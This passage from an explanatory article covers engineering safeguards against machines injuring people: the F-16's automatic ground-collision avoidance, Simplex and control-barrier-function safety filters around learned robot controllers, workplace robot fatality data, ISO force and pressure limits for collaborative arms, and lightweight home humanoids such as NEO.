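3. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
4. If that path touches the profile, with a safety buffer added, it starts the recovery.

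The software predicts the path the jet would take in a recovery rather than the path the pilot is flying. A pilot can therefore dive straight at a mountain without triggering a recovery, as long as a pull-up would still clear the mountain.

The map was an important improvement because a version from the 1980s used a radar that measured only the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. The developers demonstrated the map-based system on an F-16 in 1998, but the hardware it needed was too expensive for the fleet until the Air Force upgraded its aircraft for other reasons.

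### Why preventing collisions comes last

Griffin and colleagues give three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. If two of them conflict, the system follows the higher one and stays inactive.

"Do no harm" comes first because a computer that can pull an aircraft up can also fly it into the ground. If a faulty navigation system indicated that an upright aircraft was upside down, a recovery could roll it over and pull it downwards. Separate software therefore checks the components and blocks the recovery if one has failed.

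The second requirement ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off. FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction*, which describes an open version of the software, notes that pilots will turn off a system that constantly interferes. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably be enough for that. A system that prevents 98% of crashes and stays on saves more lives than one that could prevent every crash but is off half the time.

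Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment to find out how late the system should act. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still missed the ground. They used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

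In the 45-degree dive above, the jet loses about 220 metres of height in 1.5 seconds. Errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted manoeuvre all have to fit within that margin. Pilots flying very low can choose a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

Because it acts so late, the system also doesn't need to solve the difficult problem of detecting whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented. A pilot who is aware of the ground does not fly that close to the limit. Unlike the braking rules in Warsaw, which overrode a crew who knew they had landed, Auto GCAS rarely overrides a pilot who is right, and the pilot can interrupt it if it does.

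### Aircraft saved and situations not covered

The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported this count in December, along with plans to install the system in Israel's F-16s. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same totals but still describes a 2019 installation as planned, so the true number may be higher. The US Navy is also about to install the system in two of its jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

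The count comes from the manufacturer and leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. It is still convincing, because the system acts only when an alert pilot would already have acted, and few of the pilots counted would have recovered in time without it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths caused by flying into the ground, which would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

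Hobbs and colleagues list several conditions in which the recovery must not start:

| Condition | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Landing | Every landing is a descent towards the ground |
| Refuelling in the air | A sudden pull-up could hit the tanker aircraft |
| Speed too low | The wings cannot produce enough lift for the pull-up |
| Nose too high relative to the airflow | Pulling harder could make the aircraft uncontrollable |
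| Fault in a supporting system | The position or the prediction may be wrong |

An unconscious pilot in a slow aircraft therefore has no protection. The system also can't avoid anything missing from its map, such as another aircraft. Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system to prevent midair collisions.

### Why this override works

Auto GCAS guards against one danger, flying into the ground, and the ground stays where the map shows it. The system therefore doesn't need to recognise anything with a camera, the step that went wrong in the Cruise robotaxi's response.

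Engineers also understand very well how an F-16 moves. The height needed for a recovery depends largely on a few numbers, such as speed, dive angle, bank and load, so the developers could test across the whole range. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a set of NASA slides, gives a test plan covering speeds from 200 knots to the maximum, dives up to vertical, and upright and inverted flight. Crews simulated every run before flying it. They began with at least four seconds to spare and worked down to 1.5. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of these flights.

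Finally, pulling up is the right response in nearly every case. The air above a diving aircraft is usually empty, and the pull-up works whatever the reason for the dive. In this respect it resembles the air brake. But the pull-up needs working flight controls, so Auto GCAS protects against a pilot's failure but not a mechanical one. The designers also excluded situations where pulling up would be wrong, such as landing.

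### The Simplex arrangement

Auto GCAS uses the Simplex arrangement, which combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. In the F-16, the pilot is the unverified controller. In a robot, it could be a learned model, with a controlled stop as the backup.

A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from that state, would keep the machine safe from then on. Before the machine carries out a command, the monitor predicts the resulting state. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over immediately. This must work, because the machine is still in a recoverable state. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays in one.

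The argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it holds for a pilot, a neural network or random commands. It also still holds after any change to the main controller, whereas a driving record loses some of its value with every software release.

This kind of override needs a backup that engineers can trust. A walking robot lacks one, since even its emergency stop needs complex balancing software. The override also needs an accurate prediction of how the machine will move. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the safety guarantee doesn't hold if the real machine behaves significantly differently from the model.

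A full switch can also be abrupt. Near the limit, a robot might jump back and forth between its normal controller and maximum braking, which wears out its parts.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids these jumps by limiting commands gradually. Engineers write a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

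$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

Far from danger, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. As $h$ approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. Solving the inequality gives

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-at},$$

so if $h$ starts at or above zero, it never becomes negative. When the main controller's command breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the permitted command closest to it.

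Suppose a slow, light robot arm has to stay at least 10 centimetres from a vase. If $d$ is the distance to the vase in metres, then $h = d - 0.1$, and the arm may approach at no more than $a(d - 0.1)$ metres per second. With $a = 2$ per second, the limit is 1 metre per second at 60 centimetres from the vase and 0.2 metres per second at 20 centimetres. A command to move sideways or away goes through unchanged. A larger $a$ lets the arm move fast for longer but requires it to slow down more sharply near the vase. Choosing $a$ therefore means choosing between early and late intervention, as the F-16's designers had to.

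This simple $h$ works only if the arm can change speed almost instantly. For a heavier machine, $h$ must include the stopping distance so that some permitted command always exists.

### How much room a moving robot needs

Suppose a wheeled robot moves at $v = 1.5$ metres per second and can brake at $b = 3$ metres per second squared. It starts to brake $\tau = 0.3$ seconds after its sensors detect a danger, and a person is walking towards it at $w = 1.6$ metres per second. For the robot to be standing still before they meet, the distance $d$ between them must satisfy

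$$h = d - \left[\frac{v^2}{2b} + v\tau + w\left(\tau + \frac{v}{b}\right)\right] \ge 0.$$

Braking takes 0.5 seconds, so the whole stop takes 0.8.

| Part of the distance | Metres | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.375 | The brakes work and the tyres grip the floor |
| Delay | 0.45 | Sensors, computer and brakes respond within 0.3 seconds |
| Person's approach | 1.28 | Nobody moves faster than a normal walk |
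| Total | 2.1 | The robot detects the person and measures the distance correctly |

If the floor is wet and the robot can brake only half as hard, it needs 3.3 metres. If the person is jogging at 3 metres per second, the robot needs 3.2 metres. A filter that still uses 2.1 metres would brake too late in both cases, even though its calculations would be correct.

The result is worse when the robot does not detect a person. If the nearest thing it has detected is a wall six metres away, the filter calculates $h$ for the wall and permits full speed because there is plenty of room. The robot then hits the person at 1.5 metres per second, even though the proof that it will not hit the wall is still valid.

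A person may also come into view too late. If someone steps out from behind a shelf one metre from the robot, $h$ is already about −1.1, so the guarantee does not apply. The robot and the person close almost all of that distance during the 0.3-second delay, and the robot is still moving at about 1.4 metres per second when they collide.

Engineers can prevent this by making the robot treat every hidden space as if someone were about to walk out of it. With one metre of visibility, the robot has to slow to about 0.56 metres per second, little more than a third of its normal speed. In a cluttered home it would have to slow down constantly.

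### Filters around learned controllers

Researchers have begun to put these filters around learned controllers such as vision-language-action models (VLAs). *VLSA* (2025) introduced one of the first, along with SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles near the robot arm.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter around the VLA π0.5 on these tasks, with moving obstacles added. An arm has to touch the object it is picking up, so the filter needs to know which object to exempt. The method identifies that object by measuring which part of the image most influences one small component of the VLA's network. The filter treats everything else as an obstacle and updates the obstacles' positions 20 times a second.

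These are averages over the three obstacle set-ups, with 600 attempts for each figure:

| Task group | Collisions, no filter (%) | Collisions, filter (%) | Tasks completed, no filter (%) | Tasks completed, filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86 | 30 | 68 | 72 |
| Object | 68 | 13 | 54 | 76 |
| Goal | 83 | 27 | 65 | 85 |
| Long | 84 | 40 | 56 | 43 |

In three of the four groups, the robot completed more tasks with the filter, probably because collisions had been ruining many attempts. On the long tasks, it completed fewer in every set-up. Each correction moves the arm away from the path the VLA planned, and over a long task these deviations may add up until the arm is in positions unlike those in the VLA's training data. The largest drop in success rate, from 86.5% to 66.5%, was in the spatial group with moving obstacles.

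Even so, the share of attempts that succeeded without any collision rose from about 18% to 56% overall and roughly doubled on the long tasks. A robot that finishes fewer tasks but breaks much less is usually better.

The filter still allowed collisions in 27% of attempts. The method comes with a proof, but the proof covers only the robot's hand, so the rest of the arm can still hit things. The filter also represents each object as an ellipsoid whose shape it fixes at the start, and its tracking can be wrong. Park and colleagues showed how much tracking matters by testing a simpler filter that used each obstacle's true starting position and never updated it. With moving obstacles, the robot collided in 71% of attempts, compared with 76% with no filter and 27% with updated positions.

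The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It raised the share of SafeLIBERO attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot completed more tasks with it than without it. It ran in real time on a real arm while people moved through the workspace. Most of the earlier filter's collisions therefore seem to have been avoidable with a better filter. But about one attempt in 11 still ended in a collision, and Wilkinson and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the sensors never underestimate the space an obstacle occupies.

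*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points to the same weakness. Its learned filters preserved task success better when given the true positions of obstacles than when given camera images. With images, collision rates stayed high on tasks such as grabbing and wiping.

### Dangers outside the function

A safety filter prevents only the dangers that engineers have written into $h$. A function based on distance has no term for handing a child a knife. If engineers added such a term, the proof would be only as reliable as the software that recognises knives and children.

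Engineers can design one filter to guard against several dangers, but each added danger rules out more commands, and sometimes none remain. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop in that case, which is reasonable for a robot arm on a table but not for an aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe the problem for a jet flying close to the ground on a collision course with another aircraft. A combined system can choose a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the other aircraft, but it costs much more to develop. Separate systems are easier to verify, but something has to decide which one acts first, and avoiding the more urgent danger may steer the jet into the other.

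A rule against collisions also causes difficulty when a task involves contact. An object resting on a table counts as unsafe before the robot picks it up, because it is already touching something. Once the robot has lifted it, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter moves it back towards safety. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to stay in contact with them throughout, so its filter would have to limit how hard the robot pushes instead of enforcing a minimum distance.

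## Factory arms that limit the force of a collision

Some factory arms limit how hard they push so that they can touch people without injuring them. Most rely instead on a fence with an interlock, a switch that stops the arm when someone opens the gate. A fenced arm can use its full speed and strength, but the fence protects people only if they are outside it while the arm moves.

### Deaths inside the fence

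*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in a federal census of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them. In 32 cases the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power.

At least 24 of the 41 died during maintenance. The true share is probably higher, because the early records are brief. Of the 22 more detailed records from the second half of the period, 16 mention maintenance. Where a record describes the job, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding the cause of a problem.

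Forty-one deaths in 26 years is a small number for a whole country, even if the search missed some. Severe injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) counts 77 accidents in US reports from 2015 to 2022, and the ones involving stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Fences seem to protect people who stay outside them well, but someone has to go inside when the machine stops working.

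In July 1984, a die-cast operator entered a robot's cell without shutting off the power, and the back of the robot pinned the operator against a fixed "safety pole". Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) note in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* that the operator had 15 years' experience and that many considered the operator among the best at working with the plant's robots. According to the CDC (1985), the US public health agency, investigators concluded that the guarding was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against accidental entry.

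The usual remedy is lockout. Before going in, workers switch off the power and padlock the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. This prevents most such accidents when people do it, but it takes time, and some jobs need the power on, such as finding out why an arm keeps missing its part.

In November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers on to pallets crushed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea while he was checking whether it worked properly. The Korea Times (2023) published a news agency's account, citing police, that the robot had apparently identified the man as a box. A police official rejected this in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), saying "this wasn't a very sophisticated machine". Camera footage indicated that the man was carrying a box as he approached, which probably triggered the arm.

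The official's version is more plausible for a machine that only detects boxes. If it is right, the sensor worked correctly, since there was a box in front of it. The robot could not detect that someone was holding the box, because its designers had relied on people being elsewhere.

### Limits based on pain

The alternative is to let the arm touch people but keep the contact too weak to injure them. Engineers call this power and force limiting, and call arms designed for it collaborative robots, or cobots. A slow enough arm protects a person it has not detected, such as a visitor or a technician clearing a jam.

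In 2016, ISO published limits for contact between robots and people in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for robot installations, adopted these limits unchanged. The new edition also stopped treating an arm as collaborative in itself, and now only a complete application, including the tool, workpiece and surroundings, can qualify.

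The limits apply to both force and pressure and vary by body part. For contact shorter than half a second, they are twice as high as for sustained contact, except on the face and skull, where they stay the same. An arm may briefly press on a hand with a force of 280 newtons, roughly the weight of 29 kilograms, but may press on a face with only 65 newtons.

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, which measured how much pressure it took for 100 healthy adults to begin to feel pain at 29 places on the body. The force limits have a weaker basis. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, points out that they came from a survey of earlier literature and that nobody had verified them on people.

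The institute has since tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, as Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) report in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. To imitate pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a small block into the skin at one millimetre per second. When the pressure became slightly painful, the participant pressed a switch and the block sprang back. To imitate a collision, the team swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, about the mass a cobot brings to an impact, and gradually raised its speed until the impact hurt. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles. The team left out the neck muscle because doctors could not predict what an impact there would do.

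People differ a lot in how much force causes them pain, so setting a single limit requires a rule for choosing one level. According to *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, ISO's specification uses the third quartile, the level by which three-quarters of people have begun to feel pain. In that study, participants began to feel pain below ISO's limits, and the most they could bear was above them. Very few bruised even at that maximum. The limits therefore allow some pain but leave a margin against injury, at least for healthy adults. A child or a frail person might need lower limits.

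### From a force to a speed

An arm cannot choose the force of a collision directly, so engineers convert the limit into a speed. Zanella and colleagues treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for soft tissue. The robot arrives at speed $v$ and compresses the spring until both masses move together. At that moment the force is greatest, and the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring is

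$$\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2, \qquad \text{where} \quad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m_\text{person}} + \frac{1}{m_\text{robot}}.$$

A spring of stiffness $k$ that pushes back with force $F$ holds an energy of $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\,m}}.$$

Here $m_\text{person}$ is the mass of the part of the body that moves when the robot hits it. ISO's rule for $m_\text{robot}$ is half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the load. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load has an effective mass of 15 kilograms, which gives these speeds:

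| Body part, free to move | Force limit, brief contact (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Chest | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 |

The stiffness values match those in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide to force-limited arms. The face values also give the same speed that Zanella and colleagues calculate for a lighter arm. Their chest speed is about 10% higher than the speed these inputs give, so the chest figure is approximate.

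The speed limit for contact with the face is about a tenth of walking pace, which is stricter than another of ISO's rules. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a reduced-speed mode in the final draft of the new standard, in which any contact below 0.25 metres per second counts as safe. By the formula, a 15-kilogram arm at that speed would hit a face with about 126 newtons, nearly twice the force limit. In its guide, DGUV asks designers to prevent contact with the head through the layout of the workplace, for example by keeping the arm's path low over a table.

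### Crash tests at the German Aerospace Center

In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) of the German Aerospace Center tested how badly a robot arm could injure someone, rather than when it begins to hurt. At a car crash-test centre, they drove a 14-kilogram arm into a dummy at up to 2 metres per second. Every measure of injury to the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the best category used for cars. They then tested heavier industrial robots and concluded that, by the usual measures of head injury, a robot of any mass moving at up to about 2 metres per second does not endanger a head that is free to move.

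The robot's mass has little effect on the permitted speed once the robot is much heavier than the head. The head gets knocked away, so $m$ is close to the mass of the head alone. Even an infinitely heavy robot could touch a face at 0.11 metres per second within ISO's limit, only slightly slower than the 0.13 for a 15-kilogram arm.

The two speeds for the head, 2 and 0.13 metres per second, differ by a factor of about 15 because they guard against different degrees of injury. Car-crash measures detect severe injuries but can miss lesser ones, such as a broken tooth. Haddadin and colleagues criticised the robot standard of the time as unnecessarily restrictive, and they had good evidence that it was stricter than preventing serious injury required. A worker who shares a bench with an arm for years could reasonably ask for protection from lesser injuries too.

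The force in the crash tests rose and fell within 6 to 10 milliseconds. An arm has almost no time to react during a hard impact, so its speed has to be low enough beforehand.

### A hand against the table

All this changes when the person cannot move away. If an arm comes down on a hand that is resting on a table, the hand cannot recoil, and the effective mass of the person becomes, in practice, infinite. Then $m = m_\text{robot}$, and the formula becomes

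$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\,m_\text{robot}}}.$$

For the 15-kilogram arm, the permitted speed falls from 1.35 metres per second for a free hand to 0.26 for a brief contact and 0.13 for a sustained one. If the arm kept moving at the free-hand speed, the force would be about 1,400 newtons, according to the model, which is five times the limit for brief contact.

ISO's specification made this mistake possible by using "transient" both for a contact that is short and for one in which the person can recoil. Many cobots back away after they detect a collision, so a contact can be short even though the hand is trapped. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, compared the effects of the two readings using four commercial arms. Treating the hand as free permitted a speed of about 1.25 metres per second. They did not test at that speed because they expected the force to exceed the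 500 newtons their measuring device could take.

For a trapped hand, the formula permitted speeds of 0.28 to 0.40 metres per second. At those speeds, with the arms in the middle of their working area, the device measured forces between 289 and 427 newtons, so all four arms exceeded the limit of 280. The model leaves out the motors, which keep pushing until the arm has detected the contact and stopped. For a trapped back, by contrast, the arms stayed more than 100 newtons below the limit. The formula is useful for understanding which factors matter, but Kirschner and colleagues are right that engineers should measure the force of trapped contacts rather than calculate it.

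Haddadin and colleagues found that even a light arm can be seriously dangerous if it traps a person. When the arm is almost straight, small motor forces produce a very large force at its tip, much as a nearly straight leg can push harder than a bent one.

Stopping a robot arm does not always end the danger, because an arm that brakes on top of a hand keeps pressing on it. DGUV therefore requires a way for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

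### A blade in the gripper

Force limits are based on the assumption that the contact is blunt. Suppose an arm pushes with only 20 newtons, the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. The metal block used in the pain studies has a face of about 2 square centimetres, so the pressure under it would be 10 newtons per square centimetre, which nobody would mind. If the arm pushed a knife tip of one square millimetre instead, the pressure would be 2,000 newtons per square centimetre, but the arm's sensors would measure the same force.

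In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (2011), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues examined injuries from sharp tools held by a robot. The tests used silicone, a dead pig's leg and the arm of Haddadin, who led the study, according to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports that, without collision detection, the tools went deep into soft tissue. Haddadin's team also tested countermeasures and judged them by how much they reduced the injury.

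ISO avoids the problem in its specification by telling designers to prevent sharp contact altogether. That rules out many useful jobs, since even a screwdriver is pointed. Micheler, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, began to collect the missing data by dropping tools on pig claws and chicken drumsticks as stand-ins for human hands. With enough data, engineers could set a speed for each tool. The arm would still need a way to identify the tool it was holding, because a worker can change tools in seconds.

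### A heavier load than declared

An operator normally enters the weight of the load into the controller. Suppose someone enters 5 kilograms for the arm in the example, but the part weighs 10. The arm's effective mass is then 20 kilograms instead of 15. At its permitted speed, the arm would exceed the force limit by about 10% on a free chest and 15% on a trapped hand. The margin against injury is probably large enough to cover this excess.

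An undeclared load could have a worse effect on contact detection. Many cobots detect contact by calculating the expected forces at their joints and comparing them with the measured forces. An undeclared load of 5 kilograms registers as a constant downward push of 49 newtons. Usually the arm stops at once or sags, and somebody notices. But if the arm tolerates the difference, a hand under the load has to push up 49 newtons harder before the arm detects it.

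A change of tool or workpiece can thus invalidate the earlier measurements. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a safe speed for one point on the arm's path and one body part. Re-testing three points for two body parts after a small change to the workplace would take more than five hours. That weakens one of the main reasons for a small factory to buy a cobot, the ability to give it another job quickly.

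### What the limits cost

Zanella and colleagues calculated how fast the Franka Emika Panda, a current arm, may move without a load. The speeds in the first column below apply if the controller accounts for the arm's posture and direction and nobody can get trapped. The second column uses ISO's simpler fixed mass, and the third also accounts for possible trapping.

| Body part | Posture known, no trapping (m/s) | Fixed mass, no trapping (m/s) | Fixed mass, trapping possible (m/s) |
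|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 2.21 | 1.99 | 0.31 |
| Forearm | 1.69 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Face | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If the arm cannot detect which body part it might hit, it has to stay within the face limit everywhere and move at 0.10 metres per second. That is less than a tenth of the speed permitted for a free chest or arm. The table understates the problem for arms at work because the calculation leaves out the gripper and any load.

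How much production a factory loses depends on how much of the job consists of moving. Suppose an arm travels 1.2 metres for each part and needs 3 seconds to grip and release it. Ignoring the time to speed up and slow down, the results are:

| Speed (m/s) | Seconds per part | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.8 | 950 |
| 0.42 | 5.9 | 610 |
| 0.10 | 15 | 240 |

The slowest arm produces a quarter as much as the fastest. If each part needed a minute of screwing or polishing instead of 3 seconds of gripping, the same slowdown would lengthen the cycle by only 18%. Force limiting therefore suits slow, careful work much better than moving boxes.

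Where a force-limited arm could trap someone, it has to move more slowly with a heavy load, because the permitted speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the robot's effective mass. With four times the effective mass, the arm has to move half as fast. The Panda lifts 3 kilograms, and a larger cobot, Universal Robots' UR10e, lifts 12.5. FANUC's force-limited CR-35iA lifts 35 kilograms but normally moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second near people. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for force limiting, while ordinary arms behind fences lift car bodies.

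A slow arm can still be worth having, because the alternative is often a person doing the whole job by hand. Zanella and colleagues cite research in which people and robots working together cut cycle times by up to half compared with people alone. The factory also saves the floor space and cost of a fence.

### Baxter

Baxter was the best-known commercial test of a factory robot designed to be gentle. It was meant to work beside people without a fence. Rethink Robotics, an American company founded by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, launched it in 2012 at a price of about $22,000. Baxter had two arms and a screen for a face, and workers could teach it a task by moving its arms by hand. Rethink closed in October 2018, after disappointing sales and the collapse of a planned takeover.

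A robot gentle enough to touch people is not necessarily too weak to sell, but Baxter was limited. Each arm could lift only about 2.3 kilograms, and the joint springs that softened collisions also made it hard to place parts precisely. Many factory jobs, such as loading a machine tool, need precision of a fraction of a millimetre.

But over the same years the Danish company Universal Robots sold more than 20,000 arms that also limited their force and often worked without fences. Its UR5 had a single arm and cost more than Baxter, but it could lift 5 kilograms and return to the same position within about 0.1 millimetres. It had stiff joints and limited the force of a collision by limiting its speed and detecting contact. These sales suggest that force limiting in itself does not explain Baxter's failure, though Rethink's use of springs to limit force probably explains part of it.

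Rethink's second robot, Sawyer, came out in 2015 with a stronger and much more precise arm that still had springs, but it did not save the company. Sawyer may have been good enough but released too late, because by then Universal Robots had a lead of several years, with distributors and a range of compatible tools.

### Slowing down only when people are near

Most force-limited arms move slowly even when no one is nearby. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes an arm that moves fast while people are far away and switches to force limiting as they approach. The arm has to switch early enough to slow down before they arrive, which requires the same kind of distance calculation as the light curtain around the walking robot.

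The gain can be large if people are rarely near the arm. In the example above, an arm that always moves at its slowest speed makes 240 parts an hour. With this method, it averages about 880 if someone is near it for a tenth of the day, but only about 310 if someone is near it for nine-tenths. The method therefore adds little output where people and robots work side by side most of the time.

More detailed detection could let an arm next to a worker's elbow move faster than one that might hit a face. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* does this by linking the arm's top speed to the limits for each body part. But staying within those limits then depends on identifying the body part correctly. If the software sets the 15-kilogram arm's speed for a chest and the arm hits a face instead, the force is about 270 newtons, four times the limit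 for a face.

Measuring only distance is more robust because a laser scanner near the floor, like a light curtain, does not have to recognise what enters its field. It could still miss someone who was already inside when the arm restarted, or who leans in over a table above the beam. If that person were not pinned against anything, an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second would hit their chest with nearly 800 newtons, almost three times the limit. An arm that always kept to the chest limit would hit the same person with no more than 280 newtons.

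## Home robots built light and weak

Factory cobots limit injuries mainly by moving slowly. Some designers of home robots want a body so light and weak that it could not seriously injure anyone, whatever its software did. They would then not need to list every danger in a kitchen, because the protection would not depend on the robot recognising them. This works fairly well for bumps and squeezes, but it doesn't cover dangers from what a robot carries or forgets. A robot too weak to hurt a child also can't do many of the jobs people want done.

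### NEO, a 30-kilogram humanoid

The main example is NEO, a two-legged humanoid from the California-based company 1X. It weighs about 30 kilograms, compared with 57 for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 and 70 for Figure 02, a robot from the American company Figure AI, according to heise online's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use*. A soft polymer lattice covers its hardware, and its joints have no gaps that could pinch a finger. The specifications in 1X's *NEO* are the company's own figures, not independent measurements:

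| Property | 1X's figure |
|---|---|
| Load one arm can handle | 8 kg |
| Load it can carry | 25 kg |
| Load it can lift | 70 kg |
| Walking speed | 1.4 m/s |
| Top running speed | 6.2 m/s |
| Top hand speed | 8.0 m/s |
| Head injury criterion | Below 250 |

By these figures, NEO is light but not weak. Lifting 70 kilograms takes about 690 newtons of force, nearly five times the 140 newtons that ISO's limits for factory arms allow in sustained contact with an adult's chest. NEO presumably uses its legs and both arms to lift that much, and its software may limit it to much less force around people, in which case the protection comes partly from software rather than from weakness.

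The head injury criterion comes from car crash tests. For a head that accelerates steadily at $a$ times the force of gravity for $T$ seconds, it is

$$\text{HIC} = a^{2.5}\,T.$$

American car-safety rules allow a head injury criterion of 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for one the size of a one-year-old, so a value below 250 suggests that a blow from NEO is unlikely to cause a severe brain injury. However, 1X does not say how fast the blow was or which part of the robot struck. A blow that scores below 250 can also be very painful. An acceleration of 57 times gravity for a hundredth of a second gives a value of about 250, and producing it in a 4.4-kilogram head takes about 2,500 newtons, which is 38 times ISO's limit for the face and could easily break a nose.

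It is also unclear how much NEO does by itself. 1X describes it as autonomous by default, with a company "Expert" who can guide it remotely through chores it has not learned. But Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian article from October, describes a $20,000 robot controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Gulf News' *Meet NEO* reports that 1X accepts that more complex chores need remote supervision. When Joanna Stern tried NEO for The Wall Street Journal in October 2025, a person operated it remotely throughout. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher.

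1X has since redesigned the hands, and its videos show them pouring tea, changing light bulbs and zipping up a jacket. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, cautions that the hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. As of July 2026, the first household deliveries were due later that year, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, so there has been little time to collect data on injuries per hour of use.

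A remote operator can recognise some hazards that the software would miss, such as a toddler or a pan of hot oil. But the operator depends on the robot's cameras and a delayed connection. If sending the pictures and commands takes 0.2 seconds in total, a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres before the operator's reaction has any effect. An attacker could also break into the remote-control system. Sárosi found that most research on humanoid safety concentrates on physical safety, with fewer studies on cybersecurity.

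### How gears make an arm heavier

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so most robot joints use gears that trade speed for force. Gears also make the joint harder to push from outside. Suppose the motor turns $N$ times for each turn of the joint. To accelerate the joint, a person has to accelerate the motor's spinning part, the rotor, $N$ times as much. The person also pushes through the gears the wrong way round, which multiplies the effort by $N$ again. The rotor's inertia, its resistance to changes in speed, therefore feels $N^2$ times as large at the joint:

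$$J_\text{joint} = N^2 J_\text{rotor}.$$

With 100:1 gears, a rotor with an inertia of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ kg m² feels like 0.5 kg m² at the joint. Dividing by the square of the distance to a hand half a metre away gives the equivalent of 2 kilograms there. With 10:1 gears, the same rotor feels like 0.005 kg m² at the joint and 0.02 kilograms at the hand.

The gears and the arm's structure both add to the arm's effective mass in a collision. If the structure contributes 1 kilogram at the hand, lowering the gear ratio from 100:1 to 10:1 cuts the total from 3 kilograms to about 1, and lowering it further makes almost no difference.

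But the joint then has only a tenth of the strength, and restoring it would take ten such motors working together. Their combined inertia at the joint would be 0.05 kg m², still a tenth of the original, but they would weigh ten times as much as one motor and produce ten times the heat while holding a load. Motor weight matters less away from the hand, so designers like to put the motors there and pull on the joints with cables.

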